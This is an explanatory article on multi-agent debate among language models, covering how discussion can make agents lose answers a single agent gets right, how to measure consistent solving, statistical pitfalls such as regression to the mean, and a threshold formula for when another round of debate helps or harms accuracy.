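# When discussion among language model agents loses answers that one agent gets right

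## How language model agents debate, and how a correct answer can be lost

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one short piece at a time. When researchers run several copies of a model, or several different models, and let them exchange messages, they call each running copy an *agent*. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and settle on a group answer. Despite the name, the agents usually have no side to defend, and many researchers simply call the procedure discussion. It requires no further training of the models, only more computation when they answer.

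Discussion can correct a mistake, but it can also lead agents to a wrong answer on a question that one agent working alone would have got right. This risk matters most on questions that a single agent already answers correctly every time, because discussion has no mistakes to correct there.

### The procedure

Most later methods copy or modify a design that Du, Li and colleagues (2024) set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which first appeared in 2023. Each agent first answers the question independently and shows its working. A program then copies the other agents' responses, including their working, into a new prompt for each agent. One version of this prompt calls for an updated response "using the opinion of other agents as additional advice". All the agents revise at the same time, so each works from what the others wrote in the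 previous round. The program can repeat this exchange any number of times. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, give the revision step as a formula. Leaving out the wording of the prompt, it is

gᵢᵗ ∼ lᵢ(q, oᵢᵗ, gᵢᵗ⁻¹)

Here q is the question, gᵢᵗ is agent i's response in round t, oᵢᵗ is the set of the other agents' responses from round t − 1, and lᵢ is the model behind agent i. The sign ∼ means the response is drawn at random, so the same inputs can give different outputs.

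Researchers count rounds differently. Wynn and colleagues number the independent answers as round 0, while Du and colleagues label them round 1 in their illustrations, so "two rounds" may mean one exchange or two. A *round of discussion* is best understood as one exchange followed by one revision.

In 2023, the reasons for expecting debate to improve accuracy came largely from human practice. Du and colleagues compared the method to a student who solves an exam problem in two ways and rechecks the work if the results differ, and to a biographer who checks each fact against several sources. Their first results, with the ChatGPT model of the time (GPT-3.5), matched this expectation. Accuracy rose from 67.0 per cent for one agent to 81.8 per cent for three agents in debate on arithmetic problems with six two-digit numbers, and from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent on grade-school word problems. The margins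 of error were two to five points, and voting without any discussion produced part of each gain.

One of their examples supports discussion more strongly than the averages do. Three agents were asked for 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26 and first answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's working, all three gave the correct answer, 160, which no vote among their first answers could have produced.

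### Why copies of one model disagree

Three copies of the same language model often give different answers to the same question because each chooses its words partly at random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it makes a weighted random choice among them, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A different token early in a calculation can lead to different working and a different result. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much the weights matter. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the more probable token's share rises to about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.67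 at 2. At zero the program always takes the most probable token.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the intentional randomness of sampling from randomness in the computing system, which persists at temperature zero. One source of the system's randomness is how servers group requests into batches. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. When the software handled every batch in the same way, all 1,000 completions were identical. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, the variation at temperature zero matters mostly on a few items where two continuations score almost equally.

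Debate among identical copies of a model depends on intentional randomness. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of one model at a temperature of 0.4, reasoning that fully deterministic copies would give similar answers and have nothing to discuss.

A system's answer to a test item depends partly on chance. The system's *solve probability* for that item is the chance that it answers correctly on a fresh run. An item is *consistently solved* when a single agent's solve probability for it is close to one.

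Random variation also allows a much simpler way of using several answers, which is to take a *majority vote*. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions from one model and took the most common final answer. A majority vote is also called self-consistency when all the answers come from one model. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on grade-school word problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. They attribute the gain to correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one, the vote will return that wrong answer. The agents in a majority vote never see one another's answers, so the method is the natural baseline for measuring what the exchange itself adds.

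### Identical copies, mixed groups and critics

Many experiments use copies of a single model. This keeps differences in ability out of the comparison, but the agents then share their training and many of their blind spots. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argue that people learn from discussion because they know different things, and that a debate among copies lacks these differences in knowledge.

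Some debates use mixed groups, in which the agents run on different language models. Du and colleagues tested one such group on 20 word problems. Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two solved 17 by debating, though 20 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. Agents in a mixed group can also differ greatly in ability. The three models that Wynn and colleagues combined scored 93.2, 76.4 and 34.2 per cent on such problems when working alone, so in some of their groups one strong agent read the working of two weak ones.

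In a peer discussion, all agents have the same task. Other designs divide the work between a generator, which proposes an answer, and a *critic*, whose task is to find faults in it. In one early design, which Du and colleagues contrast with their own, one model answers, a second produces an adversarial variant of that answer, and a third moderates until the two converge. A critic has to look for faults even when the answer is right. Any objection it then makes to the result itself is mistaken, and the generator has to identify the mistake.

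Peer discussion and the critic arrangement both aim at a better answer. Debate as a method of overseeing AI has a different aim. Qian (2026) explains in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that in this kind of debate, a judge hears competing arguments about answers it may be unable to produce or verify without help.

### A correct answer abandoned

An invented question shows how a group can go wrong. A ticket costs 80 euros, and its price rises by 25 per cent and later falls by 20 per cent. What does it cost now? The rise takes the price to 100 euros, and 20 per cent off 100 brings it back to 80.

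Three agents answer independently. A and B work through the two steps and reach 80. C instead subtracts 20 from 25, gets a 5 per cent rise, and answers 84. A vote at this point would give 80.

In the first round of discussion, A recalculates and stays at 80. B, with C's short and tidy argument in its prompt, writes that the two changes combine to a rise of 5 per cent, and moves to 84. C repeats 84. In the second round, A has two responses in its prompt that both give 84, and it changes its answer to 84. B has A's previous response in its prompt, with the intermediate price of 100 euros written out, and returns to 80. C stays at 84.

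| | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Agent B | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| Agent C | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Majority | 80 | 84 | 84 |

The group started with the right answer and finished with the wrong one, although one agent held the right answer at every stage.

Each revision in a debate makes one of four transitions, and this example contains all four. A goes from right to right in the first round. B in the first round and A in the second go from right to wrong. B goes from wrong to right when it returns to 80, and C goes from wrong to wrong twice. Wynn and colleagues classify revisions the same way. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses similar terms for the two transitions that change whether an answer is right. It uses "correction" when an agent's belief in the right answer grows and "subversion" when it weakens.

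Two rates summarise the transitions. The *harmful flip rate*, which Bertalanič and Fortuna call the vulnerability rate, is the share of correct answers that become wrong after a round of discussion. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that become correct. Over the two rounds of the ticket example, agents began a revision with a correct answer three times and changed it to a wrong one twice, so the harmful flip rate was two thirds. They began with a wrong answer three times and corrected it once, so the recovery rate was one third. In real experiments, both rates vary widely between models and tasks.

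### When there is nothing to correct

If a single agent's solve probability on an item is exactly one, every copy starts with the right answer, and the two transitions that begin from a wrong answer cannot occur in the first round. Discussion can then preserve or lose the right answer, but it cannot raise accuracy on that item. It might improve the explanation that comes with the answer. This follows from logic alone and holds for any model, but only experiments can show how often discussion loses the right answer.

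Agents that all start with the correct answer probably rarely lose it. Many debate programs stop as soon as all agents agree. In the experiments of *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models to judge answers, when all three agents began with the correct verdict, it stayed correct for this reason, and the losses came from cases where the agents initially disagreed. Du and colleagues also found that when many copies of a model all gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very difficult to persuade one of them to change it.

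But real items rarely have a solve probability of exactly one. At 0.95, three independent copies all start with the right answer in about 86 per cent of runs. In the other 14 per cent, at least one copy gives a wrong answer and an argument for it, which the others then read. A majority vote over the same three copies would be right in 99.3 per cent of runs, so discussion could improve on the vote by less than one percentage point but could reduce accuracy by much more. A weaker model in a mixed group, or a critic instructed to object, can supply wrong arguments more often. Running a fixed number of rounds also gives agents more chances to change a correct answer, because each revision is a new random draw even when they all agree.

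A group can keep a right answer even when one of its agents abandons it. If three agents all start with the right answer and the majority decides, the group's answer changes only after two of them switch. The number of times agents abandon right answers is therefore a different measure from the number of right answers groups lose.

### Two meanings of "noise"

Researchers often explain such losses by saying that discussion adds noise, which can mean either chance variation between runs or misleading content from peers. Chance variation comes from sampling: an agent asked the same question twice may answer differently, even with no other agent involved. Misleading content consists of wrong answers and faulty reasoning that enter an agent's prompt and change what it writes next. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) addresses this second kind of noise. Its theoretical analysis relates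 agents' reasoning in one round to the number of wrong responses left from the previous round, and it proposes hiding the responses that look wrong. The broader term *noise from discussion* can cover any change of answer during a discussion that better evidence or reasoning did not cause.

Both kinds can occur in the same debate. *SLMJury* describes a group of three agents at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.9. Some correct agents gave way to their peers' opposing arguments, and the higher temperatures caused further random changes of answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna use "noise" in another sense, for a control condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone disturbs them.

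A majority vote tends to correct chance errors that agents make independently. But a persuasive wrong argument reaches every agent in the same round and pulls them towards the same wrong answer, which then wins the final vote.

Telling the two apart requires a comparison group. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked some agents to revise their answers with the same prompt structure but no responses from peers. Qian describes a more detailed comparison by Hao and colleagues, between agents that reflected alone, agents that saw only their peers' answers, and agents that also saw their peers' full reasoning. In the ticket example, C's argument seems to have caused B's first move from 80 to 84. To establish that, an experimenter would have to rerun B's revision many times without C's response in the prompt and count how often B still answers 84.

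## What counts as a question a model solves consistently

Before claiming that discussion lost an answer a single agent reliably gets right, researchers also need to run that agent repeatedly without discussion to check that it is reliable on the question. One correct answer cannot establish this, and five in a row are weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### Solve probability, pass@k and pass^k

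A researcher estimates an item's solve probability by running the system n times and dividing the number of correct answers, c, by n. The estimate applies only to the model version, prompt and temperature used in those runs and, for an agent that serves a simulated customer, to the way that customer behaved.

Two measures describe success over several runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. For an item with solve probability p and independent runs,

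pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 0.8 probability of answering a question correctly on each of five independent attempts, the probability that at least one is correct (pass@5) is 0.9997, but the probability that all five are correct (pass^5) is only 0.33. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k for tasks that must succeed every time. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can identify a working program among several attempts. Pass^k is a better measure of whether a single agent makes errors that discussion could correct.

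Raising c/n to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. The unbiased method imagines drawing k of the n recorded runs at random, without putting any back:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Eight successes in ten runs give a pass^2 of 28/45, or 0.62, whereas squaring 0.8 gives 0.64. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave nothing behind that affects later ones. A fresh prompt is enough for a quiz question, but if an agent edits a database, someone has to restore it before each run.

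An average score doesn't show how many items a model solves consistently. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Two models had almost the same average score but very different results on individual tasks.

| Model | Average success | Solved 20 of 20 times | Solved 1 to 19 times | Never solved |
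|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 tasks | 129 tasks | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 tasks | 408 tasks | 31 tasks |

GPT-6 Astra mostly either solves a task every time or never solves it. Kimi-K3 solves four fifths of the tasks on some attempts but not others, so a method that combines several attempts could improve its results on far more tasks. The counts of consistently solved tasks may be slightly low, because Li and colleagues scored technical errors, such as a failed connection, as failed attempts.

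### Consistently wrong answers

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement between runs does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Relying on agreement is tempting because it is easy to measure without an answer key.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such cases in trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer that a model gave at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If all 16 meant the same thing, they counted a *self-consistent error*. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

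The questions a model always gets wrong can outnumber those it always gets right. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The model got 524 questions right all ten times and 906 wrong all ten times. Each question had ten options, so the model could be wrong every time without always choosing the same wrong answer.

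Identifying a question that a model solves consistently requires an answer key as well as repeated runs, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If copies of one model all start from the same error, no agent in the group has the right answer. A different model may not share the error. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama may still have been wrong on many of the others, but less predictably.

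### How little a few successes prove

An agent that solves an item with probability p answers it correctly in all of n runs with probability pⁿ. When an agent does get all n runs right, the usual one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals 5 per cent, which is 0.05 to the power 1/n. For five runs the bound is 0.55, so an agent that gets the item right only slightly more than half the time still has a one in twenty chance of getting all five right.

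Twenty successes in twenty runs raise the bound to 0.86. A bound of 0.95 takes 59 successes without a failure, and a bound of 0.99 takes 299. Few experiments on discussion can run every question that many times.

The bound treats each item in isolation, so it is pessimistic for a test set full of items that the model always solves. But sorting a whole test set by its results puts some unreliable items in the "easy" group by luck.

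If a single agent has a solve probability of 1 on 500 items and 0.8 on another 500, we can run it five times on each item and keep only the items with five correct answers. All of the first 500 pass, and so do about 164 of the second, since 0.8⁵ is 0.328. On the next run, without any discussion, the agent would fail about a fifth of those 164. That is about 33 failures among the 664 items it had answered correctly five times out of five, or about 5 per cent.

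| Correct runs required, with no failure | Lower bound on solve probability | Unreliable items among those that pass | Failures on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.86 | 1% | 0.2% |

The opposite happens among the items that look hard, those with three or fewer correct answers out of five. They averaged 55 per cent in the runs used to group them, but each has a solve probability of 0.8, so they average 80 per cent on a fresh run, an apparent gain of 25 points.

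Items with extreme scores got them partly by luck, so their scores tend to move toward the average when measured again. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If an experimenter sorts items by a baseline score and then subtracts that same score from the group's score, discussion will appear to harm easy items and help hard ones even if it has no effect.

Cacioli found this pattern by comparing Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, with no discussion involved. Of the 187 analysed questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, 105 got reliably worse and none got reliably better. Of the 454 that it had answered correctly at most 20 per cent of the time, 163 improved and none got worse. The analysis exaggerates the contrast because Cacioli dropped questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. A question with a perfect score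 under Llama 3 therefore stayed in only if Llama 3.1 missed it at least once. Some of the change was still real, since 321 questions improved and 270 got worse overall, while shuffling the version labels rarely produced more than 229 changes in either direction.

### A split between easy and hard tasks

In an experiment at Meta, described in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had a generator write steps for cleaning a messy table of data and a critic challenge them. The score was the share of steps that operated on columns the table had. Compared with a single agent, debate lowered the score by 6.3 points on easy tasks and raised it by 3.2 points on hard ones. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the critic disrupts work that is already correct.

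They may be right, but the way they formed the groups would produce some of this difference anyway. They called a task easy if the single agent scored at least 0.95 on it and hard if it scored below 0.60, and they measured the change from that same score. They don't report a second run of the single agent on these tasks, the number of tasks in each group, or a margin of error for the two changes. The 0.95 threshold also measures the quality of one piece of work rather than the probability of solving the task, so "easy" here means that one attempt went well.

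The team ran its models at temperature zero, which should reduce chance variation but not eliminate it. The generator's prompt also stresses citing specific rows and values more than the single agent's prompt does, so their first drafts can differ before the critic has written anything. If the single agent's prompt happens to work unusually well on a task, a different prompt will probably do worse on it.

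Parmar and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.249, over 100 tasks, between the single agent's score and the change under debate. They take this as confirmation that debate does more damage where the generator is already accurate. But the single agent's score enters both quantities, the second time with a minus sign, so any chance error in it pushes the correlation below zero. Suppose debate did nothing except produce another score as noisy as the first. If r is the correlation between two such scores across tasks, the correlation between baseline and change would be

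−√((1 − r) / 2)

An r of 0.88 gives about −0.25, so two runs of the same agent could agree that closely and still produce the reported figure even if debate had no effect.

Regression to the mean lowers high scores and raises low ones without changing the overall average, so it cannot explain the average loss of 7.0 points that the team measured on 84 of these cleaning tasks with a critic that could not run code. It is still unclear whether the loss falls mainly on the tasks that a single agent does well.

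### What a clean test needs

To settle that, a researcher would run the single agent several times to sort the tasks, then run both the debate and the single agent again on every task and compare only the new scores. In the example with 1,000 items, suppose discussion scores 93 per cent on the 664 items that the single agent got right five times out of five. The single agent scores 95 per cent on those items in a new run, so discussion loses two points. Using the single agent's perfect score from the sorting runs would overstate the loss as seven points. For the data-cleaning experiment, a further control would give the generator its debate prompt but no critic.

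Fresh scores are still noisy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs, from *data noise*, which arises because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. For one answer to a randomly chosen question, the two add up:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across questions

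In the 1,000-item example, prediction noise contributes 0.08 and data noise 0.01. More runs reduce only the prediction noise. Comparing both systems on the same questions reduces the data noise, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

Even so, if the same agent runs twice on 100 items from that example, its two scores will typically differ by about four points. Scores in real experiments vary at least as much. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their conditions three times, and one model revising its own arithmetic scored 44, 55 and 46 per cent.

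Individual questions are even harder to judge from one run. Cacioli compared the two Llama versions again, using one answer per question at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions whose result changed, 25 per cent showed no reliable change over ten samples. The single answers also missed 42 per cent of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A count of answers lost in one debate run will likewise include some unreliable changes and miss some reliable ones.

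### How far apart two equivalent systems can land

The *noise floor* is the difference in score that appears between equivalent systems by chance. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured one in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, though they had set out to study whether agents do better when they share a record of failed attempts. In a version called "pull", the agent received a summary of earlier failures at the start. In "intercept", the software warned the agent whenever it repeated an action from a failed attempt. A third version shared nothing.

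Each version worked through the same 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with two trials per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, at temperature zero. The record was empty during the first trial, so the three versions should have performed alike in that trial. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then repeated the whole experiment on the same tasks and called the two runs seeds.

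| Difference in the first trial, in points | First seed | Second seed | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Pull minus no sharing | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |

The 18-point gap was statistically significant even after a correction for three comparisons (p = 0.012), so with only one seed, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy could have published it as a finding. They at first suspected that the pull software had a small real effect, but withdrew the idea when the gap reversed direction with the second seed.

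The gap between no sharing and intercept is the cleanest estimate of the floor. Its 95 per cent interval over both seeds runs from −2 to +12 points. Comparisons with pull are not between strictly equivalent systems, because pull's software still processed every turn, although it returned the text unchanged. The largest upper limit for any pair is about 15 points.

Gaps of this size are consistent with chance. The two equivalent versions got different results on 32 of the 100 tasks in the first seed and 26 in the second. If both versions are equally likely to win each of about 30 such tasks, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a gap of 10 points is unremarkable.

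The version without sharing also shows regression to the mean. In the first seed it solved 54 tasks in each trial, but only 38 tasks in both. On the second attempt, 16 of its 54 successes became failures and 16 of its 46 failures became successes, although the agent had only tried again. If a discussion had taken place between the two trials, an experimenter might have reported these changes as a harmful flip rate of 30 per cent and a recovery rate of 35 per cent.

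Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compare their result with ten published gains from systems in which agents coordinate. Seven were below 12 points, the upper limit for the clean pair, and one was between 12 and 15. The ten figures come from eight papers that used different models, tasks and units of measurement, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy present them as an illustration, not a verdict on those systems. Another weakness of the comparison is that chance differences shrink as the number of tasks grows, so a six-point gain could be reliable on 2,000 items but not on 100.

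They calculate that, if both systems attempt the same tasks, this benchmark would need 61 tasks to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 20 points. It would need 249 tasks for a difference of 10 points and 1,003 for a difference of 5. The public retail set has 114 tasks.

Their main warning is that the floor applies only to one model and one benchmark. On 30 airline tasks, the same model showed gaps of about zero. On 30 retail tasks with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gaps ranged from 3 to 20 points, and pull started behind instead of ahead. Thirty tasks are too few to establish a floor for either case, but they show that the figure of 12 or 15 points can't be assumed to hold in another experiment.

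If an agent solves an item with probability p, the probability that one of two runs solves it and the other fails is 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for consistently solved items. For 100 items with a solve probability of 0.99, the difference in score between two runs has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. A five-point loss on such items would be hard to attribute to chance, provided that the researcher selected the items using separate runs.

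## The accuracy above which another round of discussion does harm

A round of discussion usually corrects some wrong answers and loses some right ones. When nearly every agent is already right, the group has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so the same tendency to revise answers that helps a weak group can hurt a strong one. A short calculation gives the accuracy at which the gains and losses cancel.

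### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the share of agents' answers that are right before a round, r the recovery rate and h the harmful flip rate. The round corrects a share r of the wrong answers and loses a share h of the right ones, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − ph

As p rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. They are equal when p reaches

p* = r / (r + h)

If agents correct a fraction r of wrong answers and abandon a fraction h of right ones, a round of discussion changes accuracy by (r + h)(p* − p), where p is the accuracy before the round and p* = r/(r + h). The round therefore raises accuracy when p is below p* and lowers it when p is above. For example, if agents correct 20 per cent of wrong answers and abandon 5 per cent of right ones, p* is 0.80. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a round corrects 80 and loses 30, a net gain of 50. If 900 are right, a round at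 the same rates corrects 20 and loses 45, a net loss of 25.

If the rates also stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves steadily towards p*:

pₜ₊₁ − p* = (1 − r − h)(pₜ − p*)

In the example, each round moves a group's accuracy a quarter of the way to 80 per cent. A group that starts at 90 per cent falls to 87.5, 85.6 and 84.2 per cent over three rounds, and one that starts at 60 per cent rises to 65, 68.8 and 71.6 per cent. With more rounds, both approach 80 per cent.

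*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing groups of agents with single agents given similar computation, proves this convergence when the rates add up to more than zero and at most one. The upper limit means that an agent with a right answer is at least as likely to be right after the round as an agent with a wrong one. If the sum were above one, accuracy would jump from one side of p* to the other. Whether a single round raises or lowers accuracy doesn't depend on this limit.

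The formula describes the average agent, but the accuracy of the group's vote can change even when the average agent's does not. If three agents are each right 95 per cent of the time and answer independently, their majority vote is right 99.3 per cent of the time. If discussion then made them always agree but left their average accuracy at 95 per cent, the vote would be right only 95 per cent of the time.

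### Thresholds from published rates

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates in debates among copies of three small models, on arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard). The table lists their measurements and the threshold that each pair of rates implies.

| Model and benchmark | Recovery rate | Harmful flip rate | p* | Agents right after the last round |
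|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 0.73 | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 18.9% | 12.9% | 0.59 | 59.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 17.7% | 14.8% | 0.54 | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 15.8% | 21.4% | 0.42 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 0.42 | 36.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 0.13 | 14.4% |

At Qwen's rates on GSM-Hard, another round helps the average agent as long as fewer than 73 per cent of answers are right. At Ministral's rates on the same benchmark, a round does harm if more than 13 per cent are right. One round would move Ministral's accuracy about four fifths of the way to its threshold, compared with a quarter of the way for Qwen.

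In five of the six cases, the agents' final accuracy is within six points of p*. This is only weak evidence for the formula, for two reasons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives.

A threshold p* calculated from a round's own flips always matches that round's result because, by algebra, p* is above the starting accuracy exactly when the round corrected more answers than it lost. Saying that accuracy fell because the group was above its threshold therefore only restates that accuracy fell. A real test would use the flip rates from one set of debates to predict the change in accuracy in another.

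The other reason is that chance alone produces a threshold equal to the average accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, an agent always solves 500 and has a 0.8 probability of solving each of the other 500. It answers every item twice, with no discussion. The first time, it gets about 900 right. The second time, about 80 of those become wrong, and about 80 of the 100 wrong answers become right. An experimenter who mistook the second attempt for a debate round would calculate a recovery rate of 80 per cent, a harmful flip rate of 8.9 per cent and a p* of 0.90, which is the agent's average accuracy.

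Kim and colleagues reported that adding agents lowered performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45 per cent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the formula gives a p* of 0.45 if the recovery rate is 0.82 times the harmful flip rate, but describes this as an illustration rather than evidence. The ratio between the two rates can be chosen to match any reported threshold, and the actual rates for those systems are unknown.

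### Whether the rates depend on the other agents

The derivation assumes that an agent is equally likely to abandon a right answer whether all its peers agree with it or none do. This is implausible for agents that read one another's answers, and the conclusion depends heavily on this assumption.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares three ways peers could influence an agent, beyond the changes the agent would make alone. The share of an agent's peers that are right is x, and a and b set the strength of influence towards right and wrong answers, respectively. The last two columns below give the change in accuracy when a and b are both 0.3 and every agent sees the average share of right peers, so x equals p.

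| Influence of peers | Chance that wrong becomes right | Chance that right becomes wrong | Change from 30% | Change from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | a | b | +12.0 points | −27.0 points |
| Proportional to the share of peers on the other side | ax | b(1 − x) | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional to the square of that share | ax² | b(1 − x)² | −2.5 points | +1.3 points |

The threshold derived above holds only for constant influence. With proportional influence, the change is (a − b)p(1 − p), so discussion helps at every accuracy if a is larger than b and hurts at every accuracy if a is smaller. With squared influence, there is a threshold at b/(a + b), but discussion helps groups above it and hurts groups below it, because it strengthens whichever side has the majority.

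Some evidence suggests that peers matter in this way. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw part of the evidence about four candidates, and the part they all saw favoured a wrong one. An agent whose four peers also chose that candidate abandoned it 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.0 per cent when the messages came from unrelated questions. Agreement kept these agents on a wrong answer, but the experiment doesn't show that a right answer would have been equally stable.

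The rates can also change during a debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Ministral's harmful flip rate on GSM-Hard rose from 55.5 per cent in the first exchange to 70.0 per cent in the second. Team accuracy had fallen from 27.7 to 18.3 per cent in between, so agents with right answers probably had fewer peers who agreed with them. The rise is consistent with peers' answers influencing whether an agent flips, but it may also reflect a difference in which agents were still right by then.

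On a consistently solved item, nearly all of an agent's peers are right. A harmful flip rate pooled over a whole benchmark mixes these items with contested ones, which may be the majority on a hard benchmark. Qwen solved 25.6 per cent of GSM-Hard in a single attempt without discussion. The pooled rate can therefore overstate how often an agent loses right answers on easy items, even when peers have no influence. In the 1,000-item example, the pooled rate was 8.9 per cent, but the rate was zero on the items that the agent always solves and 20 per cent on the others.

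The error can be large. If 95 per cent of a group's answers are right and its recovery rate is Qwen's 18.8 per cent, corrections add 0.9 points to its accuracy in one round. A harmful flip rate of 6.9 per cent removes 6.6 points, for a net loss of 5.6. A harmful flip rate of 1 per cent removes just under one point, so accuracy hardly changes. If, at that lower flip rate, agents with wrong answers recovered half the time because almost everyone around them was right, the round would add about 1.6 points overall.

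Gains and losses cancel when the harmful flip rate is r(1 − p)/p, where r is the recovery rate and p is the accuracy. This is one nineteenth of the recovery rate at 95 per cent accuracy and one ninety-ninth at 99 per cent. Whether discussion harms easy items therefore depends on very small rates, which take many observations to measure. As with solve probabilities, ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 independent trials without a failure, and agents in the same debate do not revise independently.

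### Adding a verifier or a critic

A reliable check on proposed changes would raise the threshold, p*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers a verifier, such as a set of software tests, that can block a change of answer. Suppose that accuracy is 95 per cent, that Qwen's rates on GSM-Hard apply, and that the verifier lets through 90 per cent of changes from wrong to right. The round then helps if the verifier lets through fewer than 13 per cent of changes from right to wrong. With Ministral's rates, the limit is 0.7 per cent. A verifier that blocked every harmful change would raise p* to one. A fair comparison would also give the single agent access to the verifier.

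A critic is less dependable, because it may object to right answers. Parmar and colleagues derived what they call the *debate benefit condition* for a generator working with a critic. It uses three probabilities:

- g is the generator's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right before the critic reads them.
- c is the critic's accuracy, the share of outputs that it judges correctly.
- f is the repair probability, the chance that the generator produces a right replacement once the critic has correctly found an error.

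Each output falls into one of four cases.

| Generator's output | Critic's judgement | Result if the generator complies |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | Stays right |
| Right | Objects | Becomes wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | Becomes right with probability f |
| Wrong | Approves | Stays wrong |

Only the middle two cases can change accuracy. The critic rescues a wrong output with probability (1 − g)cf and ruins a right one with probability g(1 − c), so it helps on average when

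(1 − g)cf > g(1 − c)

Dividing both sides by (1 − g)(1 − c) puts the condition in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

f × c/(1 − c) > g/(1 − g)

Suppose the generator is right 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4) and the critic is right 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9). If the generator can repair every error the critic finds, the critic helps, because 9 is greater than 4. If it can repair only a fifth of them, the critic's odds are multiplied by one fifth to give 1.8, which is less than 4, so the critic does harm.

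This is the threshold formula again, with a recovery rate of cf and a harmful flip rate of 1 − c. Parmar and colleagues also include a compliance rate, the share of objections the generator acts on. It multiplies both rates equally, so it changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

They put f at about 1 for detecting errors, where the repair is to withdraw a false alarm, about 0.5 for correcting a cell in a table, and about 0.2 for open-ended work. The condition then gives the accuracy that the critic has to exceed:

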